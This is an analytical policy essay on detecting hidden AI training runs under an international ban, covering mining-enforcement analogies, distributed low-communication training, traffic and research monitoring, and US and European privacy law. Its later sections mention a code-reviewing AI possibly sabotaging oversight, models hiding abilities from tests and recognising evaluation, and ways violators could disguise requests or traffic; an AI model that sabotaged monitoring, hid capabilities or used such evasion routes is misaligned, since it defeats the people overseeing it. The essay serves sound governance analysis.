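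Iranian officials found another 267,000 illegal cryptocurrency mining machines in the Iranian year that ended in March 2026. Even so, Javan's *استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز معادل مصرف برق ۴ استان* later put the illegal load at 3,750 MW, compared with the grid company's 2025 estimate of 2,000 MW. These totals are rough. ForkLog's *Nearly 400,000 Illegal ASIC Miners Discovered in Iran* quotes a Tehran electricity official who put the load at 1,400 MW, and officials who have to explain blackouts may be tempted to overstate mining's share.

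Authorities looking for illegal crypto mining have used human informants as well as electricity data. Iran offers rewards for tips, according to *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026). In Russia, the Moscow region asks residents to report unusually high meter readings, the constant hum of cooling fans and hot floors, according to РИАМО's *Жителям Подмосковья разъяснили последствия незаконного майнинга*. Such a search involves everyone in a block of flats, including people who own no mining machines.

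A Russian case from November 2026 shows how much electricity a site can use before anybody finds it. Somebody had tampered with the meter at a hangar in the Krasnoyarsk region, and the cryptocurrency mine inside used about 5,000 MWh over roughly half a year, according to RusCable's *«Россети Сибирь» пресекли незаконное подключение к электросетям майнинг-фермы в Красноярском крае* (2026). That is an average of about 1.1 MW, enough to run 1,000 H100s. A 10^24 FLOP training run on sixteen H100s would need only about 350 MWh.

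### How training differs from mining

Theft gave the utilities a reason to investigate, because they were supplying power they hadn't billed for. Somebody training a model has less reason to steal power. At 15 US cents per kWh, two years of electricity for 16 H100s would cost about $50,000, a tenth of the price of the chips. If the customer paid every bill on time, the utility would notice only a large, steady load.

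Training also uses equipment with legitimate purposes. Police who find a room full of cryptocurrency mining machines know what the machines are for, but gaming cards and AI chips could be rendering video or running a permitted model.

Other differences between mining and training help the authorities. A miner earns money every day, so a mine that runs for six months may pay for itself before the police arrive. A training run produces little of value until it is well advanced, so the authorities could find a two-year run after 18 months and still stop it. They would often have that much time, since Rahman estimates that a violator under a ban would have reason to continue a run for up to about two years, compared with four and a half months today, because better chips and methods would no longer overtake a slow run so quickly. The extra time helps only against very small clusters, since larger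 ones finish in days or months.

The machines in a cryptocurrency mine work independently, so miners can scatter them among many buildings without reducing their output. Chips that train a model together have traditionally needed very fast connections, which has kept them in one place and made the site bigger and easier to find.

Figures on illegal cryptocurrency mining make very high detection rates look implausible for small training sites. Iran appears to have found about a quarter of its illegal mining machines, whereas the authorities might have to stop 99.7 per cent of illicit training attempts in server rooms of 100 chips. The mining figures don't give a detection rate for hidden training, because some differences between mining and training make training easier to detect and others make it harder.

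### Training over ordinary internet connections

Low-communication training could remove the need to keep chips together. In ordinary large-scale training, many machines each train a copy of the model on different data. After every step, they pool their adjustments, which cover all of the model's parameters, so that the copies stay identical. Epoch AI calculates that sending these adjustments over a typical home connection would make a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 take 5,000 years to train.

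In the low-communication method, each machine trains independently for many steps, then compresses and shares its accumulated adjustments. In the 2023 paper that introduced DiLoCo, the best-known version, quality fell only slightly with up to 500 steps between exchanges. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which wastes more computation as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates a factor of six for 10,000 sites.

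*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes a company that links several of its own large clusters from a community that pools small machines over the internet. The company's data centres would still be visible from orbit, but most of the community's machines would be too small to see.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest community runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. According to Rahman, the largest published run to use a DiLoCo-type method is now the one that trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. The run took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the model matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. The machines spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing, so they lost little time to slow connections.

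That run was far above the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft would require approval, and about half of the 10^24 FLOP at which it would ban training outright. The computation used in such projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take them past the ban's threshold within three months. Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to catch up with the leading companies this decade, because they would struggle to gather enough chips. This would be less reassuring under a ban, because violators would only have to reach a fixed limit, not keep up with the leading companies.

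Volunteers have assembled computing power on that scale before. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed, a training run would reach 10^24 FLOP in about five days. Training a model this way would be much less efficient than simulating proteins, because the machines would have to exchange more data and many would have too little memory.

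All of these projects were public, so they are evidence that training over the internet works, but not that anybody could do it in secret. A project that recruits strangers online is easy for the police to find, though they might have to reach participants in dozens of countries to stop it. A single operator with several hidden sites would be harder to find. Rahman concludes that such an operator could stay below the reporting threshold, but he extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of the model to runs with up to 250 times as many, so the conclusion is much less certain for the largest runs than for those near 10^24 FLOP.

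### What an internet provider can see

If all the chips are in one building, the internet provider can see almost nothing useful. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the distinctive traffic passes between the chips on the building's internal network. The outside connection carries only occasional transfers, such as data downloads.

A training run spread over several sites has to send model updates over the internet. Nearly all internet traffic is now encrypted, so the provider cannot read it, but the provider can still see which addresses a customer exchanges data with, how much data passes in each direction, and when. A training run might appear as repeated transfers within a small group of addresses, with about as much data going out as coming in, whereas most households receive far more than they send.

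Rahman nonetheless counts traffic monitoring among the countermeasures that are likely to fail. In his simulations, each site in a run of more than 10^25 FLOP needs less than 40 megabits per second, and the average American home connection can upload faster than that. This comparison makes evasion look somewhat easier than it would be, because households rarely use their full capacity. A site that sent 40 megabits per second all month would upload about 13 TB, which a provider could easily notice in a home. The same traffic would look much less unusual coming from a business that hosts video or backs up its files elsewhere. Rahman also thinks a capable operator could hide the pattern without slowing the training.

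Barnett also thinks that providers could look for suspicious transfers but that competent adversaries might defeat them. Koopmanschap and Barten call outside traffic a weak signal at best. None of them tested a detector on real traffic, and Rahman says more research is needed, so these are informed opinions rather than measured failure rates.

Slowing everyone's internet connection would do more. In Rahman's simulations, cutting each site from 100 to 10 megabits per second raises the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run about 90-fold. The average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second, so a government would have to take away most of the speed people now pay for. Rahman considers this politically unacceptable and thinks there are too many broadband customers to check for compliance.

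### What a stronger check would require

Each internet provider sees only its own customers, but investigators who combined the records of many providers might find groups of addresses that regularly exchange data. Every provider would have to keep a history of whom each customer communicates with and share it across borders, and these records would still not show what the data contained.

For the authorities to read encrypted traffic, software companies would have to keep a copy of each user's keys or build in another method of access, and governments would have to outlaw encryption without such access. The same encryption protects bank payments, medical records and conversations between journalists and their sources, so any weakness would also expose those. Inspectors who decrypted the traffic would still have to recognise its long lists of numbers as adjustments to an AI model.

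The alternative to watching the network is to put a hardware-enabled mechanism in each device that could examine the work before the machine encrypts it. Every computer powerful enough to contribute to the training would need one, and a government that could monitor what all those chips compute would have little need to watch network traffic.

MIRI's proposal to tap every cable into a facility avoids these problems because it applies to declared sites whose owners have agreed to it. The owners of undeclared sites have not agreed, and a government that wanted the same access everywhere would have to impose it on homes.

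Sceptics see this as a reason to give up on the approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would take an unrealistic degree of control over all such infrastructure. The paper also warns that physical detection of the largest training runs could become unreliable within a decade if training across distant sites keeps improving.

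Rahman would rely on chip tracking, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work. MIRI expects a secret frontier-scale network to need tens of thousands of sites, so one of its technicians would very likely leak its existence. But a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit needs so few chips that one or two people could maintain them all.

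## Monitoring researchers and the AI systems that do research

Someone who hides a small cluster in an ordinary office still has to know how to train a model on it. Once hardware is too common to watch, that knowledge becomes the scarcest thing a violator needs, and the authorities have more reason to monitor the people who have it. They would look for secret training runs and for research into cheaper training. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research.

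MIRI's draft would have every member state set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the forbidden topics, explains the limits to them and punishes violations. States could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Other governments would want proof that all this was happening. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), by one of the drafters, catalogues 28 mechanisms that might provide it. Scher does not say which research to ban, and he is uncertain how easy verification would be.

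### How many people have the skills

Scher and colleagues give several counts, which differ enormously depending on what skill means.

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to building the most advanced models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
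| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Several million to tens of millions |

The smallest figure reflects common opinion in the field. David Luan, who ran an AI research lab at Amazon, put the number of people he would trust with a very large computing budget at under 150. The figure of 5,000 starts from the 2,708 names credited on six companies' models and adds a margin for companies that do not publish such lists. The largest is based on proxies such as the 4.8 million students who have taken Andrew Ng's online machine learning course. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

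That estimate covers people who could advance the frontier. Far more people could follow a published recipe, so once a few chips were enough for dangerous training, the authorities would also have to worry about the larger groups in the table.

The number would also change over a decades-long ban. If the list began with 50,000 people, 5,000 more acquired the skills each year, and nobody dropped off, it would hold 200,000 names after thirty years. Open-source code and AI assistants that explain it would make the skills easier to acquire. The ban would tend to reduce the number of skilled people, because companies would stop hiring for the work, students would choose other subjects and unused skills would fade. But people would still learn the basic methods, because small models would stay legal.

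A short list also makes secret programmes easier to detect because, as Barnett points out, a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into one without anybody noticing their absence. He adds that researchers could get around the list by moving to a country that refuses to cooperate.

### Research that needs only a few chips

If important discoveries required large laboratories, inspectors could find the researchers by finding the laboratories. Barnett (2025) tested this premise in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, using two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers had used and estimated the computation and hardware used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

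About half of the innovations could have been made with 8 or fewer H100s. Capping total computation at the amount used to train the 2019 model GPT-2 would also have ruled out only about half. The experiments behind the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips. One H100 could do that much computation in 11 hours at the speed MIRI's drafters assume.

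Nine of the 36 used almost no computation, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and needed only a brief test. Some brief tests still took a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, a way of dividing training among many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

So about half of these discoveries could have been made with the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft lets anyone keep undeclared. The research ban would make such work illegal, but the register of clusters would not reveal it. Scher calls clusters of under 8 H100-equivalents "effectively undetectable" and says he knows of no method that could reliably find them all, although he did not study the question in detail.

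The finding could err in either direction. Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and private work at closed companies such as OpenAI. He also left out post-training. But researchers with little hardware could have run it for longer or designed leaner experiments. The hardware used for new innovations was growing about 2.1-fold a year, and if that continued, the median innovation of 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s. It is unclear whether researchers would need that much or would use it only because they had it.

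A small experiment also may not show whether an idea works in a large model. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* argues that some advances show their value only at scale, as the transformer's growing advantage over older designs suggests. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the piece also appeared, objects that the three largest advances under discussion all came from experiments of about 10^19 FLOP. The commenter thinks the important question is whether small experiments can predict which ideas will work at scale, even if the gains are smaller in those experiments.

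Under a ban, small experiments would be more informative than they are now, because researchers would not have to extrapolate as far from them. A company today has to know whether an idea will work in a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while a violator with a hundred chips would only need it to work at around 10^24 FLOP. Scarcity might also push researchers toward ideas that need less hardware. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek, which had limited access to advanced chips because of US export controls and trained DeepSeek-V3 with 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours, on more powerful chips, for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

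### The 28 mechanisms

Scher sorts his 28 mechanisms by target. Eight are meant to find secret projects, twelve to monitor organisations that have declared themselves to the authorities, five to check what declared chips are doing, and three to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, do not verify anything directly. Within each group he ranks the mechanisms by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits, and he accepts that some might prove undesirable.

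Scher considers three kinds of violator: a competent state running a secret project, an established AI company that mostly obeys the law, and a rogue academic or other researcher who has few resources and may act out of conviction. The table applies seven of the main mechanisms to them. Scher does not rate each mechanism against each violator, so the last three columns are inferences from how the mechanisms work.

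| Mechanism | Who bears the intrusion | Secret state project | Declared company | Lone researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid whistleblowers | Hardly anyone | Useful if the project is large | Strong | Weak |
| Interviews | Everyone on the list of researchers | Weak | Strong | Useful if the person is on the list |
| International search warrants | A few suspects, very deeply | Weak if the state obstructs | Strong | Strong after a tip |
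| Sting operations | People the agents approach | Weak | Some use | Useful if the person needs help or chips |
| Resident auditors | Company staff | None | Strong | None |
| AI-assisted code review | Company staff, lightly | None | Strong | None |
| Software on work devices | Company staff, all day | None | Strong | Weak |

### Looking for secret projects

Scher ranks whistleblowers first. Their value depends on how many people know about the project. If each member had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 99 per cent for a project of 500 people, 63 per cent for 100 people and 2 per cent for two.

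Members of a state project would not act independently, because the state would select them for loyalty and could threaten their families. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak and that the FBI checked the background of each one. Even so, the article describes people as the most likely source of leaks in any secret project.

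The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, is the precedent for paying informants. It gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects thanks to their tips, and Scher reports that it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. This works for cases against companies because they can pay large fines. A state running a secret project would not pay one, so other governments would have to fund the reward, and Scher and colleagues warn that this could look like paying citizens to betray their own countries. Their draft emphasises asylum instead, citing a 1949 US law that let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families.

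An informant in a closely watched laboratory also needs a safe way to make contact. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that encrypted messaging does not protect someone whose screen is on camera or whose computer the employer has tampered with. Among other measures, it suggests that every employee visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so that a long conversation does not give an informant away. This would turn an optional channel into a duty for the whole staff, but it would still intrude on them less than most of the alternatives.

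Interviews can reach people who would not come forward on their own. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to interview staff at the sites they visit. Under MIRI's draft, the US and China would interview people who used to work on banned topics or now work on related ones, and would track where they work. The precedent for tracking jobs is a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year.

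The workload depends on how many people are monitored. Interviewing 50,000 researchers once a year would take about 200 interviews every working day, which an international agency could manage. Interviewing 10 million people with basic AI skills would take about 40,000 a day.

A good liar could get through an interview, and a state could coach its scientists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends neutral locations with guarantees of privacy and safety, whereas MIRI's draft would let the researcher's home country observe the interview to prevent misconduct. An observer from a government with something to hide would make it much harder for the researcher to tell the truth. Scher also suggests research into lie detection. He notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests, even though scientists have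 not established that the tests are reliable for screening. He would use a weak signal only as a reason to investigate further.

Search warrants are useful once police have a reason to suspect someone, but small clusters give them few such reasons. Researchers tend to record their ideas and experiments, so their computers and files would often show what they had done. Scher proposes international warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country had agreed to, so that governments could not go easy on their own people and foreign officials could not search at will. The closest precedent is again the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state cannot refuse a challenge inspection. No state has ever requested one, so there is no record of how well these inspections work against a government that resists. For a lone researcher, a domestic warrant would often be enough.

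In a sting operation, undercover agents would pose as recruiters for a secret project, or as violators looking to buy or rent chips. Police already use such methods against drug dealers, terrorists and people trying to obtain materials for weapons of mass destruction. Stings would make recruitment dangerous, because any offer might be a trap. They would do little against a person who worked alone on chips they already owned, or a state that recruited through its own military. They also require the government to deceive people who may not have been planning to break the law.

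Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would be the best ways to find secret projects. Agencies could intercept communications and look for unusual hiring or chip rentals. But he expects AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with much of a physical footprint. Lone researchers with strong convictions might give themselves away by publishing their results.

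### Watching declared companies

The authorities can demand much more from a known organisation that wants to stay in business. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. MIRI's draft would place American and Chinese auditors in selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI developers. This would be awkward for companies with trade secrets and for governments that suspect each other of spying. An auditor would also have a harder job than a nuclear inspector, since code that uses a forbidden idea can look like any other code.

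To handle the volume of code, an AI system would read all of a company's research and production code, and perhaps its documents and experiment logs, and report only possible violations to inspectors. Programmers already use automated tools to find bugs and security flaws. AI review is one of the less intrusive options because inspectors would see little of the company's private work, but they would have to know that the company was submitting all its code and that nobody could trick the reviewing system. Scher adds that the reviewing AI might itself sabotage the process.

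Monitoring software on work computers would record what employees did. Many companies and government agencies use similar software for security, but oversight by outside inspectors would be new. Employees would lose most of their privacy at work. They could evade the software by using a private laptop at home, so Scher suggests that the highest-risk researchers might have to work in secure rooms without personal devices, as people who handle classified information do.

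If inspectors reviewed the code of every sizeable training run at declared sites, they could also catch people who did their research elsewhere. Somebody who found a better training method on a few hidden chips might want to use it on a large cluster at one of these sites, where inspectors might notice that nobody had published or approved it. Code review would not stop a violator who had enough hidden chips for the final run.

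Companies could also have to register research plans in advance, submit papers for approval before publication, or have five or more employees from different divisions sign statements that no banned work was going on. Scher thinks such statements would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Registration would mostly prevent accidents and make it harder for violators to claim they had misunderstood the rules.

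### How much research would continue

Scher informally estimates that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people find enforcement credible. He reasons that most people and companies obey the law, that penalties could include prison, and that investors would withdraw.

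At the threefold annual rate, the compute needed for a dangerous model falls 16-fold in 2.5 years. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, the same fall would take 25 years with a tenth of the effort. Progress might slow by less if many of today's researchers duplicate one another's work, or by more, since people working in secret would have trouble sharing results.

Most of the remaining effort would come from people who were hard to deter. The largest group of mechanisms monitors declared companies, and would therefore cover many people who would probably have complied anyway. This monitoring would still help governments that need evidence of each other's compliance, but it would do little about states with secret projects or the few individuals who believed the ban was wrong.

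### When AI systems do the research

The case for monitoring researchers assumes that AI research needs human researchers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reviewed the evidence on this in August 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for international tools to control the pace of automated AI development. IFP's review is a useful check on MIRI's view because IFP does not favour a general halt and wants governments to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse.

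IFP concludes that there is empirical evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that it will arrive by 2028, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has made a simple forecast that these systems will do over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses and achieved a 97 per cent improvement, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. The comparison group was small, and Anthropic ran the study itself.

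The evidence that automation is speeding up progress is weaker. Anthropic's tests suggest that its recent Mythos models are above the earlier trend, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no acceleration as of August. IFP adds that full automation might only sustain the current trend.

To help a violator under a ban, though, AI would only need to replace colleagues who were too risky to recruit, not speed up the whole field. A project that would once have taken 100 people might then need two, which in the earlier example cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 63 per cent to 2 per cent. That would leave few people to interview or for an undercover agent to approach. The list of skilled researchers would also be much less useful, since somebody who had never worked in AI could direct the system. Governments cannot stop a copied model at a border as they can a researcher, and Scher notes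 that some smaller models run on consumer hardware.

Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement comes into force. He sees one advantage for enforcement in this, because intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than intensive monitoring of people. That is true when an AI system works on its own inside a company, but much less so when a person is typing the requests, because a record of what the model does then also records what that person asked.

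Monitoring would move to the content of inference, with software examining the requests sent to a model, the tools it used and the answers it gave, and flagging anything that resembled banned research. AI companies already screen for some dangerous uses, such as biological weapons, and Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covered everything would be much harder. Users might disguise their requests, for example by splitting a project into ordinary programming questions. The screening would also cover everyone who used the service, so monitoring that began with tens of thousands of researchers would extend to ordinary people asking for help with their code.

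Neither this screening nor a rule allowing chips to run only approved models would work on chips that the authorities do not monitor. The closest precedent for such a rule is the copy protection on digital films and music, which Scher says has a poor track record. Developers could try to make approved models unable to do AI research by filtering their training data or training them to refuse, but these methods are currently unreliable.

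An agreement could also intervene earlier, by preventing the development of models that can do AI research. Scher suggests that it might allow code to make up no more than 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the model to score below a limit on tests of AI research. These restrictions would also make new models worse at ordinary programming, one of their main commercial uses. The tests could miss hidden abilities, because nobody can yet determine the most a model can do, and models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

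If a capable model already existed when the ban began, the authorities would have to keep it from spreading, and Scher doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state. The methods behind the model would be even harder to contain. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that a company can keep a model's parameters on secured servers, but insights about algorithms are also in documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation.

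Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest challenge. Until AI systems can do most research, a hidden project needs both experts and chips, so the authorities can find it by looking for either. After that, it needs only chips, and the authorities must search for clusters that may be too small to find.

How much a small hidden cluster could achieve is uncertain. The same 16 chips would have to split their time between running the AI researcher and testing its ideas. If progress depends mainly on experiments, a small project would stay slow however clever its AI was, but if it depends mainly on good ideas, a few copies of the AI working around the clock could achieve a lot. Scher notes that researchers disagree about this, and that nobody outside the leading companies has established how much a lack of computing power holds back those companies' research.

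## Privacy, speech and mistaken suspicion

If a dangerous training run ever needs only a few chips, the authorities will have to look for it in ordinary homes. Violators would be so rare that even a very accurate test would mostly flag innocent people.

Suppose a country has 100 million homes, 100 of which contain a forbidden training run, and a test catches 99 per cent of violators but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The test would flag 99 violators and about 100,000 innocent households, so roughly one flag in a thousand would be correct.

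These error rates are probably too low. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used readings from inside the chip and still mistook 3.1 per cent of half-minute recordings of other work for training. Longer recordings would presumably reduce the mistakes, but a search that relied on electricity meters would have much poorer data.

### What a second check changes

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. If it is equally accurate, and the authorities act only on homes that both tests flag, about 100 innocent households remain alongside 98 violators.

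Mistakes are rarely that independent. A household that runs medical equipment day and night will look suspicious on both an electricity meter and a thermal camera for the same reason. The table shows what happens if the second test also flags a tenth of the households that the first wrongly flags, and what happens if the authorities act on households that either test flags.

| When the authorities act | Violators missed | Innocent homes flagged | Flags that are right |
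|---|---|---|---|
| The home fails a single test | 1 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| It fails both of two unrelated tests | 2 | 100 | 1 in 2 |
| It fails both, and a tenth of the first test's mistakes recur | 2 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| It fails either of two unrelated tests | 0.01 | 200,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Only the last rule reaches the 99.9 per cent interception rate that 100 attempts would require, and it puts more innocent people under suspicion than any other rule.

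The authorities would also have to repeat the test. If they ran it once a year for thirty years and it wrongly flagged different homes each time, about 3 million households would come under suspicion at least once. Monthly tests would raise that to about 30 million. If the test kept wrongly flagging the same homes, far fewer people would have to explain themselves, but they would have to do so repeatedly.

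The harm to a flagged household depends on the follow-up. A letter asking for an explanation takes an hour to deal with and causes some worry. A visit brings officers to the door, perhaps in view of the neighbours, and leaves the household to prove that it is not training AI illegally. A device search is much worse, because the owner may lose the computer for weeks and the examiner will probably see unrelated messages, photographs and work files. The search would have to be thorough, because a training program can run under any name.

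A pair of officers who made four visits a day could cover 1,000 homes in a working year, so 100 pairs could visit all 100,000. The visits would cost the government little, so the expense would hardly discourage it from using a bad test.

Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. According to EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group), the Sacramento Municipal Utility District worked with police for more than a decade to search smart-meter data for signs of cannabis growing. AsAmNews' *Judge rules police can't use electricity data to hunt pot grows* (2025) reports that the utility searched the records of its 650,000 customers and sent the police over 33,000 tips. If each tip concerned a different customer, the utility reported 5 per cent of its customers, fifty times the false-alarm rate in the example above. One man the police targeted was using medical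 equipment. Utility officials had also sent text messages noting that some high-usage households were Asian.

The utility's analysts admitted that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain high usage, according to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025). Their threshold for suspicion was 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 and fell steadily afterwards. Sixteen H100s running constantly would use about twice the 2014 threshold. A gaming card run the same way would use about 330 kWh a month, bringing an average American home to only about 1,200 kWh. A threshold low enough to catch it would flag a large share of homes.

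### Searching homes from outside

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In most criminal investigations, the police need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime in the particular place to be searched. American courts decline to put a percentage on probable cause, but a flag that is right once in a thousand times is surely not enough, while one that is right half the time might be.

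The authorities would need a second check to justify a warrant, but the most informative second checks may require a warrant.

In 1992 federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana in his Oregon home. They scanned it from a car with a thermal imager and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the scan was a search. Under its rule, when the government uses a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it previously could not have known without entering, the surveillance is presumptively unreasonable without a warrant. The government argued that a blurry picture of heat showed nothing intimate, but the Court answered that all details in the home are intimate.

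The agents who scanned Kyllo's house already had tips from informants and his utility bills. A van that scanned every house on a street would have no such grounds, so the ruling seems to forbid a general thermal search for hidden chips. But the ruling applies to devices that are not in general public use. Thermal cameras that clip onto a phone are now cheap, so a government could argue that the protection has lapsed.

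Smart meters raise a harder case, because utilities collect the readings for their own purposes. Naperville, Illinois, fitted meters that recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes, kept the data for up to three years and did not let residents opt out. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that collecting this data was a search, because appliances have recognisable patterns of use and the data can reveal when people are at home. But it held that the search was reasonable without a warrant. The judges saw little risk of prosecutions, noting that using too much electricity "is not yet a crime in Naperville". The collection was also unrelated to law enforcement, and the city had a substantial interest in modernising its grid.

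Enforcing a ban in homes would remove the circumstances on which that conclusion rested. The Seventh Circuit warned that it might decide differently if a city took readings at shorter intervals or made the data easier for the police to get. Enforcement would need easier police access and also shorter intervals, since 15-minute totals are too coarse to single out a gaming card.

Franklin (2021), writing in the North Carolina Law Review, thinks even the original ruling understated the privacy interest, because the search takes place in the home and never stops. Franklin would bar governments from obtaining detailed data about an identifiable person without a warrant or consent. Consent would do little to help enforce a ban, because violators would refuse it.

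In Sacramento the police did receive the data, and the residents who sued won, but on limited grounds. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) found that the utility had broken a state confidentiality law by giving the police customers' names, addresses and consumption data in response to regular requests for whole zip codes. The police made these requests on the utility's own form, which had a statement about an "ongoing investigation" already printed on it. The court ordered the utility to stop releasing zip-code data to the police when there is no ongoing investigation.

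The Sacramento County Superior Court rejected the claim under California's constitution, as well as all claims against the city and its police chief. A legislature that wanted to allow searches for illicit training could therefore try to write an exception into the confidentiality law. The judgment did not settle whether the Fourth Amendment would allow that.

Inspectors might have more success if they asked to enter. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that housing inspectors need a warrant if the occupant refuses them entry, but that a judge may grant one for reasons that apply to a whole area, such as the age of the buildings. A government could use the same model to propose annual inspections of registered computers. These would probably intrude more on privacy than housing inspections do, because inspectors would have to look at what somebody's computer was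 doing rather than at wiring and drains.

### Records that companies hold

Most of the data that could reveal a hidden training run belongs to companies. Under the American third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as cheques at a bank or the numbers they dial. Sales records for graphics cards and ordinary monthly electricity bills probably fall under this doctrine. In 2011 another federal appeals court let police obtain traditional meter readings from a utility without a warrant.

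The Supreme Court has since limited the doctrine for records of people's movements. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a phone company had given police a record of the masts that a robbery suspect's mobile phone had used. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, but left open whether obtaining a shorter period would be.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police carried out a search when they acquired phone location data from Google, even though the data covered only two hours. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had obtained a warrant for data on phones within 150 metres of the bank. Google first gave them anonymous records for 19 users, then longer records for nine, and finally the names of three, one of whom prosecutors charged. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals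 court.

These rulings would cover tracking researchers by their phones, or requesting the names of everybody who had visited a suspected site. They matter less to the search for the chips themselves, unless courts extend the same reasoning to other records, such as an internet provider's history of whom each household exchanges data with. That history reveals a good deal about the household, and nobody can easily do without an internet connection, but it also resembles the list of dialled numbers that the Court left unprotected in 1979.

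Tracking each gaming card in a register by a signal from inside the home could be a search under a 1984 U.S. Supreme Court decision. As the Court recalled in the Google case, it held then that police conducted a search when they used a radio beeper to tell whether an object was in a private residence. A location check that showed only which country a chip was in would tell the police much less.

The Virginia procedure could also be a model for limiting the harm to innocent people in a search for hidden training. Analysts could examine records without names, discard most of them, and ask for identities only at the end. But the Virginia police began with a known crime at a known place and time, whereas an agency looking for undiscovered training runs would begin with every home in the country, and the judge would have no particular place to name in the warrant.

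Google told the Court that it has stored these location records on users' own devices since July 2025 and can no longer answer such warrants. Utilities and internet providers could not do this as easily, because they need some of their data to bill customers and run their networks, but they could keep less of it.

### Bulk surveillance in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights held in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021) that intercepting communications in bulk does not in itself violate the European Convention on Human Rights. The court found that the British system did violate the Convention, because no independent body authorised the interception, warrant applications did not specify the categories of search terms, and analysts could use terms linked to an identifiable person without prior internal approval.

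An agency that scanned internet traffic for signs of low-communication training might be able to satisfy those conditions, but it probably could not demand the power to decrypt everything. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the same court held that Russia had violated the Convention by requiring the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt messages that only the sender and recipient could read. Complying would have weakened the encryption for every user.

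In 2014 the European Union's Court of Justice struck down an EU directive that made telephone and internet companies store data about all their customers' communications for six months to two years. In 2016 it ruled that member states may not require general and indiscriminate retention of such data to fight crime.

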